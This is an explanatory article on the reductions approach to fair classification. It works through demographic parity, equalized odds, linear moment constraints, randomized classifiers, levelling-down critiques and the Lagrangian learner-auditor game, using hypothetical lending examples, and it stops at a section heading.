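# The reductions approach to fair classification

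## Fair classification and the three places to intervene

The reductions approach to fair classification is a machine learning method for training a classifier, a program that makes yes-or-no predictions about people, so that it treats groups such as races or sexes alike by some chosen statistical measure. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method. In computer science, a reduction solves a new problem by turning it into one that already has a solver, in this case ordinary classification. The method runs as a game between a learner and an auditor. The learner fits an ordinary classifier to the training data, the auditor finds the fairness constraint that the classifier violates and raises the penalty for violating it, and the learner fits again with the new penalties applied to the data. After enough rounds, a random mixture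 of the fitted classifiers is close to the most accurate classifier that the constraint allows.

### A bank and two groups

A binary classifier is learned from past cases, such as a bank's records of people who took out loans. For each person, the bank has features X (income, payment history, loan size), a label Y, which is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if they defaulted, and a protected attribute A, such as race or sex, that defines the groups to be treated fairly. A learning algorithm searches a family of rules, such as decision trees or neural networks, for a classifier h that turns X into a prediction h(X) of 1 or 0. The bank lends when the prediction is 1. Many credit models instead code default as 1, the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine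 learning, call this a frequent source of confusion.

A hypothetical bank has 320 past customers, half in a group called Blue and half in a group called Green. The only feature is whether a customer's payment record was strong or weak.

| | Strong record, repaid | Strong record, defaulted | Weak record, repaid | Weak record, defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 90 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 160 |
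| Green | 30 | 10 | 30 | 90 | 160 |

An algorithm that optimizes only for accuracy predicts 1 whenever people with the given features repay more often than not. Customers with strong records repaid 75% of the time and customers with weak records 25% of the time, so it approves those with strong records and rejects those with weak ones. This rule gets 80 of the 320 people wrong, an error of 25%, and no other rule does better on this table. Adding group membership (Blue or Green) as a feature would not help, because customers with strong records repaid 75% of the time in both groups.

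The results look very different by group, and three rates describe them. The selection rate is the share of a group that the bank approves. The true positive rate is the share it approves of those in the group who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share it approves of those who would default.

| | Blue | Green | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 120/160 = 75% | 40/160 = 25% | 160/320 = 50% |
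| True positive rate | 90/100 = 90% | 30/60 = 50% | 120/160 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 30/60 = 50% | 10/100 = 10% | 40/160 = 25% |

The rule rejects 50% of creditworthy Green applicants but only 10% of creditworthy Blue applicants. The overall error is 25% in each group, so a bank that compared only accuracy would miss this gap. The rule does not use A, but the gap arises because 120 of the Blue customers have strong records and only 40 of the Green customers do.

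That is also why deleting the protected attribute from the data helps so little. In real data, other features stand in for it. A ZIP code often tracks race, and many weak clues, such as the websites someone visits, together predict their sex well. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these stand-ins redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A second problem, which the invented bank doesn't have, is too little data about one group. If a bank has lent to thousands of Blue customers and only a handful of Green ones, the algorithm may learn what predicts repayment among Blue customers and do little better than guess for Green ones.

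### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Demographic parity demands that every group receive the positive prediction at the same rate. In symbols, with the vertical bar standing for "given that":

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a] = P[h(X) = 1], for every group a.

The right-hand side is the pooled rate for everyone. Agarwal and colleagues measure a classifier's disparity, the amount by which it violates the constraint, as the largest gap between any group's rate and the pooled rate. At the bank, the pooled rate is 50%. Blue's rate is 25 percentage points above it and Green's is 25 below, so the disparity is 25 points. They describe demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Green's rate is a third of Blue's, so an employer with those figures would fall far short of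 even the four-fifths rule.

Equalized odds demands that every group have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y] = P[h(X) = 1 | Y = y], for every group a and for y = 0 and y = 1.

When y is 1, the condition applies to true positive rates. Blue's 90% is 15 points from the pooled 75%, and Green's 50% is 25 points from it. When y is 0, the condition applies to false positive rates, where Blue is 25 points from the pooled 25% and Green is 15 points from it. The largest of the four gaps is again 25 points. This definition allows predictions to differ between groups only as far as the true outcomes do. Equal opportunity is a weaker definition that keeps only the condition on true positive rates.

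Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds to fix two flaws in demographic parity, building on objections in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). One flaw is that the bank can satisfy parity while treating a group carelessly. Suppose it keeps its rule for Blue, which approves 75%, and approves 75% of Green by lottery. Demographic parity holds exactly, but about 75 of the 120 approved Green customers will default, against 30 of the 120 approved Blue customers. The bank's records will then seem to show that Green customers are a poor risk. This could happen without malice, if the bank has too little data on Green. The lottery violates equalized odds because it gives Green true and false positive rates of 75% each, while Blue's are 90% and 50%.

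The other flaw of demographic parity is that it can rule out a perfectly accurate classifier. A bank with perfect foresight would approve the 62.5% of Blue customers who repay and the 37.5% of Green customers who do, and these unequal approval rates violate demographic parity. To restore parity, the bank would have to knowingly misclassify at least 40 of the 320 customers. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, since its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group.

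Equalized odds has a weakness too, because it assumes the label is accurate. That assumption is fairly safe when the label records whether someone repaid a loan, but not when it is a manager's rating of an employee. If the ratings are biased, a classifier can match them equally well in every group and still reproduce the bias. For labels of that kind, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity, which doesn't use Y. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan go further, writing that if nobody can agree on an adequate label, it may be right to suspend the use of supervised learning, because a classifier trained only for accuracy on the same labels has the same problem. They also report the complaint that when groups repay at different rates, even the best possible predictor will usually have unequal error rates, so equalizing them means serving some group worse than the data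 allow.

When base rates differ, meaning that one group has a higher share of positive labels than another, some definitions of fairness are incompatible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that in this case an imperfect classifier whose positive predictions are correct equally often in every group cannot also have equal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. Demographic parity and equalized odds are also incompatible in this case, unless the predictions carry no information about the label.

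The arithmetic behind Chouldechova's result fits on one line. If p is a group's base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of its positive predictions that come true, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

At the bank, three-quarters of approved customers repay in each group, so the middle factor is 1/3 for both. The first factor is 100/60 for Blue and 60/100 for Green, whatever rule the bank uses. If the true positive rates were equal, the false positive rates would have to differ, so someone has to choose a definition of fairness before an algorithm can enforce it. The same identity underlies the dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe,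 the company behind the score, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found that both claims were true of the data, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

### Where a method can act

*Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods for reducing disparity by whether they act before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data before a standard algorithm uses it, for instance by giving some examples more weight. In-processing changes the training itself so that the resulting model meets the fairness constraint. Post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off score.

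Agarwal and colleagues criticized all three approaches as of 2018. Most methods that built fairness into training worked for only one family of classifiers, and they often replaced the desired definition of fairness with a weaker one, such as a lack of correlation between prediction and group. Their guarantees tended to require strong assumptions about the data. Pre-processing worked with any learning algorithm, but each technique served a particular definition of fairness, and classifiers trained on the single modified data set it produced often still showed much disparity. Post-processing had proven guarantees and handled more definitions, but it could miss the most accurate fair classifier, and it required each applicant's group at decision time, which a bank may not know.

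The goal of "A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" was therefore a method that could use any base classifier as a black box, as the pre- and post-processing methods do. It should accept a wide range of fairness definitions, including both of those above (the general form is a set of linear constraints on group averages). It should also come with a proof that the result is as accurate as the constraint permits, up to errors that shrink with more data and computation. Finally, it should make decisions without the protected attribute A, although the training data must still include A because the auditor cannot compare groups without it.

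Weerts and colleagues classify the reductions approach as in-processing, which is the usual label, but the fit is slightly awkward. The base algorithm needs no information about fairness or groups. It repeatedly receives a data set with a cost on each possible prediction and returns the best classifier it can find. At the level of the base algorithm, this resembles pre-processing with revisions each round. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* notes that the lines between the categories are not always clear, and gives resampling of the training data as a method that straddles two of them.

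### From a workshop paper to a software library

Agarwal, Beygelzimer, Dudík and Langford presented a preliminary version of the paper at a 2017 workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Hanna Wallach joined them for the full paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Stockholm in July 2018. By then, other researchers had extended the workshop version, including Kearns and colleagues, who addressed protected attributes that combine into very many groups.

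Dudík, at Microsoft Research, started a Python package called Fairlearn in 2018 to go with the paper. At first it held little besides the reduction. According to Fairlearn's *About Us* page, when Dudík and Wallach tried to take the research into industry, they found that practitioners usually had more basic fairness problems to deal with before any algorithm could help. Relatively few needed to reduce disparity in a yes-or-no classifier, and many of the real tasks involved predicting a number or ranking people. Practitioners commonly needed a way to measure disparity in the first place.

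The project changed accordingly, and by May 2020 the toolkit paired its algorithms with an interactive dashboard for assessing models. Microsoft's white paper *Fairlearn* (2020), published that month, warned that nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee that it is fair. Fairlearn moved from Microsoft's control to independent governance in 2021. The library still includes the reduction, as a class named ExponentiatedGradient after the auditor's update rule. The class wraps any standard classification algorithm that accepts weighted data. In 2019, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu extended the approach to regression, the prediction of numbers.

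## Fairness definitions as linear constraints on a randomized classifier

Demographic parity and equalized odds both compare averages, such as the approval rate in one group and the approval rate among everyone. Agarwal and colleagues write such comparisons in one general form, so that a single algorithm can enforce any definition that fits it:

Mμ(h) ≤ c

Here μ(h) is a list of averages that describe the classifier h. M is a matrix of fixed numbers, and each of its rows combines some of these averages into one constraint. The list c holds the largest value each constraint allows.

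### Moments and the matrix

The averages in μ(h) are conditional moments. A conditional moment is the average of some function of the prediction over the people in a fixed event:

μ_j(h) = E[g_j(X, A, Y, h(X)) | ℰ_j]

The function g_j gives each person a number between 0 and 1, and the event ℰ_j determines whom to average over. For demographic parity, g_j is the prediction, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so each moment is a selection rate. With two groups, a and b, the three moments are μ_a for group a, μ_b for group b and μ_all for everyone. Parity requires μ_a and μ_b to equal μ_all. The general form allows only "at most" constraints, so each equation becomes two inequalities, and M has four rows.

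| Constraint | μ_a | μ_b | μ_all | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a's rate is no higher than the pooled rate | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Group a's rate is no lower than the pooled rate | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group b's rate is no higher than the pooled rate | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Group b's rate is no lower than the pooled rate | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

For example, the top row means μ_a − μ_all ≤ 0. With zeros in the last column, the constraints require exact parity. Replacing the zeros with 0.05 lets each group's rate differ from the pooled rate by up to 5 percentage points, and a user can set a different tolerance for each row.

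Equalized odds uses the same g_j but narrower events. It averages the prediction separately over people who would repay and people who would default, both within each group and across all groups. With two groups, this gives six moments, and M has eight rows and six columns. The block of numbers in the table appears once for people with Y = 1 and once for people with Y = 0, with zeros everywhere else. Equal opportunity keeps only the block for Y = 1.

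Other choices of g_j and ℰ_j give other definitions. If g_j is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise, the four rows above require equal error rates in every group. A user can also stack the rows of two definitions in one matrix. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become vacuous if the definitions contradict each other, as some do when base rates differ.

### Why the event must not depend on the classifier

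Predictive parity requires that the same share of positive predictions be correct in every group. It conditions on the prediction, so the set of people it averages over changes with the classifier. Calibration similarly conditions on the score, requiring that the same share of people with a given score have a positive label in every group. Agarwal and colleagues exclude both definitions because the conditioning event ℰ_j may depend on features, group and label, but not on the classifier h.

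A random mixture of two rules that satisfy predictive parity exactly can violate it, as the bank with 320 past customers shows. The rule of approving only strong payment records satisfies predictive parity, because 90 of 120 approved Blue customers repay and so do 30 of 40 approved Green ones, which is 75% in each group. The perverse rule of approving only weak records also satisfies it, because 10 of 40 approved Blue customers repay and so do 30 of 120 approved Green ones, which is 25% in each group. If the bank tosses a fair coin for each applicant to decide which rule to use, on average it approves 80 Blue customers, of whom 50 repay, and 80 Green customers, of whom 30 repay. The repayment rates among approved customers are then 62.5% for Blue and 37.5% for Green, a gap of 25 points.

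If two rules each approve the groups at equal rates, any mixture of them does too, because choosing between the rules at random doesn't change the number of people in each group.

In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) call a group measure linear if it is a weighted sum of rates over fixed sets of people, and linear-fractional if it is one such sum divided by another.

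| What must match across groups | Rate | Among whom | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Prediction is 1 | The whole group | Linear |
| Conditional parity | Prediction is 1 | Group members with chosen features, such as a strong record | Linear |
| Equalized odds | Prediction is 1 | Group members with the same label | Linear |
| Equal accuracy | Prediction is right | The whole group | Linear |
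| Predictive parity | Label is 1 | Group members with prediction 1 | Linear-fractional |
| False omission rate parity | Label is 1 | Group members with prediction 0 | Linear-fractional |

The exclusion is narrower than it looks. Suppose a bank demands that at least 70% of approved customers repay in each group. Multiplying out the fraction gives

0.7 × P[h(X) = 1 | A = a] − P[h(X) = 1 and Y = 1 | A = a] ≤ 0,

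which is linear and conditions only on the group. What the form can't express is that two such fractions must be equal at some unknown value. Celis and colleagues get round this by trying a series of narrow ranges for the value, solving a linear problem for each range and keeping the most accurate answer. If the lowest group's rate must be at least 80% of the highest, with an allowance of 0.01, that takes 80 problems. The number grows exponentially with the number of such definitions to enforce at once. A newer method, in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), controlled predictive parity, false omission rate parity and equal opportunity together in its experiments.

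Agarwal and colleagues list treatment equality among the definitions that fit their form, which is doubtful for the same reason. Treatment equality requires every group to have the same ratio of false negatives to false positives. Both numbers depend on the classifier, so the constraint is linear only if the ratio is fixed in advance.

### Drawing the classifier at random

A randomized classifier Q is a probability distribution over the classifiers in a family. To make each prediction, the user draws one classifier h from Q and applies it. The error of Q is then the average of the individual errors, weighted by how often each classifier comes up:

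err(Q) = Σ Q(h) err(h)

The moments average in the same way. Over a random person and a random draw of h, the moment is the expected value of g_j inside the event, divided by the probability of the event:

μ_j(Q) = Σ Q(h) E[g_j(X, A, Y, h(X)) · 1{ℰ_j}] / P[ℰ_j] = Σ Q(h) μ_j(h)

The symbol 1{ℰ_j} is 1 for people in the event and 0 for everyone else. The last step works because P[ℰ_j] does not depend on which h is drawn, so we can divide each term by it. With predictive parity, the denominator would be the mixture's approval rate, which changes with Q.

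The task is now to choose Q to minimize err(Q) subject to Mμ(Q) ≤ c. This is a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimization problem, because the error and every constraint are linear in the probabilities Q(h). Randomizing replaces a search over separate classifiers with a search over a continuous set of mixtures, and it often lowers the best achievable error.

### A lender with three classifiers

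Suppose 40% of a lender's applicants are in group a and 60% are in group b. In group a 24% would repay, and in group b 42.3% would, so about 35% of all applicants would repay. The lender can choose among three classifiers: h1 (the most accurate), h2, and a rule that refuses everyone.

| | Selects from a | Selects from b | Pooled rate | Disparity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 20% | 50% | 38% | 18 points | 10% |
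| h2 | 42% | 32% | 36% | 6 points | 14% |
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 35% |
| h1 a quarter of the time, h2 otherwise | 36.5% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 0 points | 13% |

Of the three classifiers, only the one that refuses everyone satisfies demographic parity exactly. A lender limited to a single classifier would have to raise its error from 10% to 35% to achieve parity.

Mixing h1 and h2 achieves parity with much less added error, because they deviate from parity in opposite directions. Under h1, group a's rate is 18 points below the pooled rate, and under h2 it is 6 points above. If w is the probability of using h1, the two deviations cancel when 18w = 6(1 − w), which gives w = 1/4. The error is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 14% = 13%. Adding some chance of refusing everyone would preserve parity but raise the error, so this is the best exactly fair mixture. Randomizing reduces the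 error added by parity from 25 points to 3, but it leaves some applications to chance, which many people find objectionable.

A lender that tolerates some disparity can use h1 more often. Each 6 points of disparity it accepts lowers the error by 1 point, until it uses h1 alone at 18 points. A tolerance of 5 points gives an error of about 12.2%. The tolerance applies to each group's distance from the pooled rate, so the distance between the groups can be larger, and here it is 8.3 points.

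### Levelling down

Per 1,000 applicants, the fair mixture accepts 66 more people from group a and 81 fewer from group b than h1 does. Refusing everyone would satisfy the constraint just as well, but neither group would benefit. Philosophers call achieving equality by making the better-off worse off "levelling down", and many consider it a strong objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that parity constraints routinely have this effect. A parity constraint requires the groups' rates to match but doesn't fix the level at which they match, so maximizing accuracy determines that level. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate fair classifier therefore tends to approve some borderline people in the worse-off group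 and refuse some in the better-off one.

They checked this on the reductions approach by running the introductory example from Fairlearn's documentation, with decision trees up to ten levels deep instead of four. The example uses the Adult data set to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They equalized selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in three separate runs. Each time the gap between the groups narrowed from both sides, which reporting only the gap would have hidden. Men's selection and true positive rates fell while women's rose, and women's true negative rate fell while men's rose.

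How bad it is to satisfy a fairness constraint by making one group worse off depends on what the classifier distributes. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a cancer screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its designers adjust it to miss fewer cancers in Black patients until further changes would reduce accuracy too much, but some gap remains. They could close the gap by missing more cancers in white patients, but no Black patient would benefit. Lending from a fixed fund is different because money refused to one person can go to another.

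Some people defend levelling down in certain circumstances, and Mittelstadt and colleagues give examples for and against it. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone while the courts considered same-sex marriage, which supporters saw as a step towards extending the right. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them. Both acts treated everyone alike but had different purposes, and a parity constraint contains no information about purpose or about how scarce the benefit is.

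They object to losses for one group that don't benefit the other, and by that standard the lender's mixture is a mild case. Of the three classifiers, only h2 approves more of group a than h1 does, and it also approves less of group b, so the gain to a requires the loss to b. A larger family might contain a classifier that approves more of a and the same share of b. Even then, the most accurate fair mixture might approve less of b, if that reduced accuracy less.

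A stricter parity constraint can also lower the welfare of both groups, as Hu and Chen (2019) proved in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. Something similar happened in practice when Meta, under a legal settlement, adjusted its delivery of housing ads to match the racial and gender mix of the eligible audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) compared 36 pairs of identical ads with and without the adjustment. The adjustment narrowed the gaps, but the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average. The auditors examined one ad group by group, and both groups saw less of it in four of six tests. The ads had budgets of only $20 each, and Meta's system is not a classifier trained by the reductions approach. However, its compliance measure shares the weakness of parity, because showing an ad to fewer people can satisfy it.

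### Capping each group's loss

Equalizing a different quantity doesn't remove the problem. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that even a measure inspired by concern for the worst-off can get worse in every group if the rule requires only that groups be equal. The remedy is to replace the equality requirement with a limit that each group must meet separately.

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, apply such a limit to prediction error and call it bounded group loss. For a predictor f, a measure of loss ℓ and a cap ζ_a for each group, it requires

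E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ_a, for every group a.

For a yes-or-no classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The bounded group loss constraint has the form Mμ ≤ c, where the events are the groups, the moments μ are the groups' average losses, and c holds the caps. M has one row per group, with a 1 in that group's column and zeros elsewhere. Since the events are fixed, a randomized predictor's loss on each group is again a weighted average of its component predictors' losses, so the same method applies. Fairlearn's reductions module includes this constraint.

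Making predictions worse for one group never helps satisfy another group's cap on loss. A cap can also be impossible to meet, whereas a lender that can refuse everyone can always satisfy parity. If no available predictor gets a group's loss below the cap, *Fair Regression* takes this as a sign that more data on that group or more informative features are needed.

Minimax fairness goes further and makes the largest group error as small as possible. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) solve that problem and a relaxed version, identical to bounded group loss, which minimizes overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen cap. They also give a short argument against equalizing errors. Suppose a model has the same error e in every group. A minimax model has the smallest possible largest group error, so none of its groups can have an error above e. Equalizing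 errors therefore can't make any group better off than under the minimax model, and may make some worse off.

An experiment on the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and by sex, compared a minimax model with the 2018 reduction set to equalize error rates. The equal-error model misclassified about 38% to 39% of each group. The minimax model's group error rates ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%, so every group did better. These are errors on the training data, and the size of the difference may be partly due to the experiment's simple linear classifiers. In principle, one could equalize errors at about 32.5% by taking the minimax model and adding mistakes in every group but the worst-off one, which would be pointless but less harmful than the equal-error model.

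Caps on error don't guarantee anything about who gets approved. The original rule used by the bank with 320 customers is already minimax fair, because no rule based on payment records has a lower error in either group. Yet it rejects creditworthy Green applicants five times as often as creditworthy Blue ones.

The lender's figures show a sharper conflict, between parity and a cap on each group's error. A classifier's error in a group is at least the difference between the share it approves and the share who would repay. Since h2 approves 42% of group a when only 24% would repay, it is wrong about at least 18% of that group. The same arithmetic shows that h1, with an overall error of 10%, is wrong about at most 14% of either group. Under a cap of 14%, the best choice is h1, which approves 20% of one group and 50% of the other. The parity mixture breaks the cap because it is wrong about at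 least 14.5% of group a. It also breaks the "no-harm" rule of *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which forbids raising any group's error above its level under the original classifier. Compared with h1, parity gives group a more loans but also more mistaken decisions. Whether this harms the group depends on whether a loan that someone can't repay is a benefit.

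When approval itself is the benefit, a lender can set a minimum selection rate for each group instead of capping the group's error. Mittelstadt and colleagues call these minimum rate constraints, and they are also linear. If the lender must approve at least 30% of each group, its best mixture uses h1 about 55% of the time. This mixture approves 30% of a and 41.8% of b, with an error of 11.8%. Group b loses less than under parity, but the groups' approval rates still differ by almost 12 points. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied a related rule in a mathematical model of lending with a separate cut-off score for each group. Giving more weight to the worst-off group's loss never lowered any group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to equality could lower the advantaged group's.

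Floors can also achieve full parity if the lender sets them high enough, but usually with a greater loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised women's selection rate to match men's without lowering men's, and lost more accuracy than under ordinary demographic parity. When they raised women's rate only to its level under ordinary parity and left men's unchanged, they lost less accuracy than under parity, but a gap between the two rates remained.

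Caps and floors also require someone to choose a number. Parity has an obvious target, a gap of zero, but a cap on false positives has none, because a classifier that labels everyone negative has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues measured how overall error changes with the cap on the COMPAS data. The most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping the rate at 5% in every group brought the overall error to 39%, and eliminating false positives brought it to 44%.

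## The Lagrangian and the game between learner and auditor

An ordinary learning algorithm can't directly minimize err(Q) subject to Mμ(Q) ≤ c, because it minimizes a single total and has no place for side conditions. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for optimization under constraints, moves the conditions into the total:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λ_k (γ_k(Q) − c_k)

In this formula, γ_k(Q) is the kth row of Mμ(Q), such as one group's selection rate minus the pooled rate, and c_k is its limit. The difference γ_k(Q) − c_k is positive if Q violates the constraint and negative if Q is strictly within it. Each λ_k is a nonnegative multiplier. The error and the rates are estimates from the training data, because the true values are unknown.

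### Multipliers as prices

A multiplier sets how much error counts as equivalent to one unit of violation. The table shows the four demographic parity constraints applied to the lender's three classifiers. The error is 10% for h1, 14% for h2 and 35% for refusing everyone. The fair mixture uses h1 a quarter of the time and h2 the rest of the time.

| Constraint | Violation by h1 | Violation by h2 | Violation by the fair mixture |
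|---|---|---|---|
| Group a's rate is no higher than the pooled rate | −0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Group a's rate is no lower than the pooled rate | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Group b's rate is no higher than the pooled rate | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Group b's rate is no lower than the pooled rate | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |

Suppose the second constraint has a multiplier of 0.5 and the others have multipliers of 0. Then L is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.19 for h1 and 0.14 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.11 for h2. The negative violation lowers L for h2, which now has the lower total although it makes more mistakes.

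With only two groups, every number in the table is a fixed multiple of the selection gap, which is group b's rate minus group a's. Group b has 60% of the applicants, so the pooled rate is closer to group b's rate. Group a's distance from the pooled rate is 0.6 times the gap, and group b's is 0.4 times. A single weight on the gap can therefore replace all four multipliers. For example, a multiplier of 1/6 on the second constraint is equivalent to a weight of 0.1 on the gap.

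### Why the worst prices recover the constraint

Suppose the lender commits to some Q, and an opponent then sets the prices to make L as large as possible, with no upper limit. The lender should choose Q to solve

min over Q of (max over λ ≥ 0 of L(Q, λ)).

If Q satisfies every constraint, no multiplier can raise L above err(Q), because each one multiplies a number that is zero or negative. The auditor does best by setting every multiplier to zero, which makes L equal to err(Q). If Q violates a constraint, even slightly, the auditor can increase L without limit by raising that constraint's multiplier. For h1, a multiplier of 100 on the second constraint brings L to 18.1, and a multiplier of 1,000 brings it to 180.1.

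A lender that expects the worst-case Lagrange multipliers will therefore never choose a Q that violates a constraint. Among the Qs that satisfy all the constraints, it will choose the one with the lowest error, which solves the original problem. For this lender, that is the fair mixture, with an error of 0.13. If no Q satisfies all the constraints, the worst case is infinite for every Q and the problem has no solution.

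### What each player chooses, sees and is paid

The learner and the auditor play a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The learner chooses Q to minimize L(Q, λ), and the auditor chooses λ to maximize it. The auditor can affect only the part of L that comes from constraint violations, not the part that comes from error.

The auditor uses only the amount by which Q violates each constraint, so it doesn't need to know how the classifiers work. Its Lagrange multipliers change the learner's loss for each prediction.

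A saddle point of L is a pair of plays from which neither player can gain by changing only its own play. The name comes from the middle of a saddle, which is the lowest point in one direction and the highest in the other. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm stops at an approximate saddle point, where neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by such a change.

### The auditor's best response and the budget

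Unbounded multipliers make the argument simple, but the auditor then has no best response to an unfair classifier, because the auditor could always increase the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues therefore require the multipliers to sum to at most a constant B.

Each unit of budget that the auditor places on a constraint adds that constraint's violation to L. If no violation is positive, setting every multiplier to zero is therefore a best response. Otherwise, a best response is to put the whole budget on the most violated constraint, because moving any of it elsewhere would lower L or leave it unchanged. Against h1 with B = 10, the auditor puts all 10 on the second constraint, and L is 0.10 + 10 × 0.18 = 1.90. Splitting the budget equally between the second and third constraints, both of which h1 violates, would bring L to only 1.60.

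The most the auditor can extract from any Q is therefore

err(Q) + B × (largest violation, or zero if there is none).

A finite B penalizes unfairness without forbidding it, so B has to be large enough to make the learner choose a fair classifier. In the lender's case, starting from the fair mixture, each extra point of probability on h1 lowers the error by 0.04 points and adds 0.24 points of violation. This reduces the penalized error only if B is less than 1/6. With B = 0.1, the learner would use h1 alone, with a penalized error of 0.118 and the full disparity of 18 points. With any B above 1/6, it chooses the fair mixture exactly.

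Nobody knows this threshold in advance, but there is a general bound on the violation. The learner could always switch to a fair classifier and incur a loss of at most that classifier's error, so it will accept a violation only if B times the violation is no more than the resulting reduction in error. Error can't fall by more than 1, so at an exact saddle point no violation exceeds 1/B. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the method to more than two classes and sets B to 1 divided by a tolerance chosen by the user. A tolerance of 0.05 gives B = 20.

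The bound is often loose. With B = 10 it allows a violation of 10 points, although the lender's actual violation is zero. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) shows that if some solution satisfies every constraint with a margin, the equilibrium multipliers add up to at most the range of possible errors divided by that margin. If the lender tolerates a disparity of 5 points, refusing everyone satisfies each constraint with a margin of 0.05. Errors range from 0.10 to 0.35, so the multipliers add up to at most 5. This limit on the multipliers doesn't apply under exact parity, which leaves no margin because a rate can't be both strictly above and strictly below the pooled rate.

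A very large budget B can slow the algorithm, since the number of rounds it may need grows with the square of B.

### Solving the lender's game

Suppose the auditor moves first and announces a price p per unit of selection gap. The gap is 0.30 under h1 and −0.10 under h2, so the learner compares these totals:

- h1: 0.10 + 0.30p
- h2: 0.14 − 0.10p
- Refuse everyone: 0.35

The classifier with the lowest total is h1 when p is below 0.1 and h2 when p is above it. The total for h1 rises with p and the total for h2 falls, so the auditor gets the most at p = 0.1, where both totals are 0.13.

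If the learner moves first instead, it can choose the fair mixture, whose gap is zero. The Lagrangian is then 0.13 again, whatever multiplier the auditor chooses. The fair mixture and the multiplier of 0.1 therefore form a saddle point, and the value of the game equals the lowest error that parity allows.

The fair mixture is in equilibrium with a multiplier of 0.1. At that multiplier, the learner gains nothing by shifting probability between h1 and h2, and because the mixture's fairness gap is zero, the auditor gains nothing by changing the multiplier. A multiplier of zero is also a best response to the fair mixture, but the learner would then go back to h1.

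The equilibrium multiplier also measures how much accuracy the lender gives up to meet the constraint. It is 1/6, which matches the 1-point drop in error for every 6 points of disparity the lender tolerates.

### Why the order of play does not matter

Moving second in a game usually helps. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who has to reveal a choice first will lose to any competent opponent, but a player who reveals only that all three are equally likely gives the opponent no advantage. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in every zero-sum game with finitely many choices, if both players may randomize, the expected outcome under best play is the same whoever goes first.

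In the lender's game, the order of moves matters if the learner can't randomize. Suppose B = 10 and the learner must choose a single classifier before the auditor sets the multipliers. The Lagrangian would then be 1.90 for h1 and 0.74 for h2, so the learner refuses everyone, which gives 0.35. If the auditor moves first, the value is only 0.13. This duality gap of 0.22 disappears once the learner can choose a mixture of classifiers.

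Agarwal and colleagues can exchange min and max because L is linear in Q and in λ, and each player's set of choices is convex and compact. Convex means that any mixture of two allowed choices is also allowed. Compact means, roughly, that the set is bounded and includes its edges, so a best choice exists. The budget makes the set of multipliers compact. A family of classifiers may be infinite, but on a fixed data set it can produce only finitely many lists of predictions, and the mixtures of those lists also form a compact set.

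Min and max can be exchanged without bounding the Lagrange multipliers. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) first make the exchange with unbounded multipliers, using Maurice Sion's minimax theorem, which requires only one of the two sets to be compact. They then bound the multipliers to guarantee that their algorithm converges.

### What goes wrong with a fixed price

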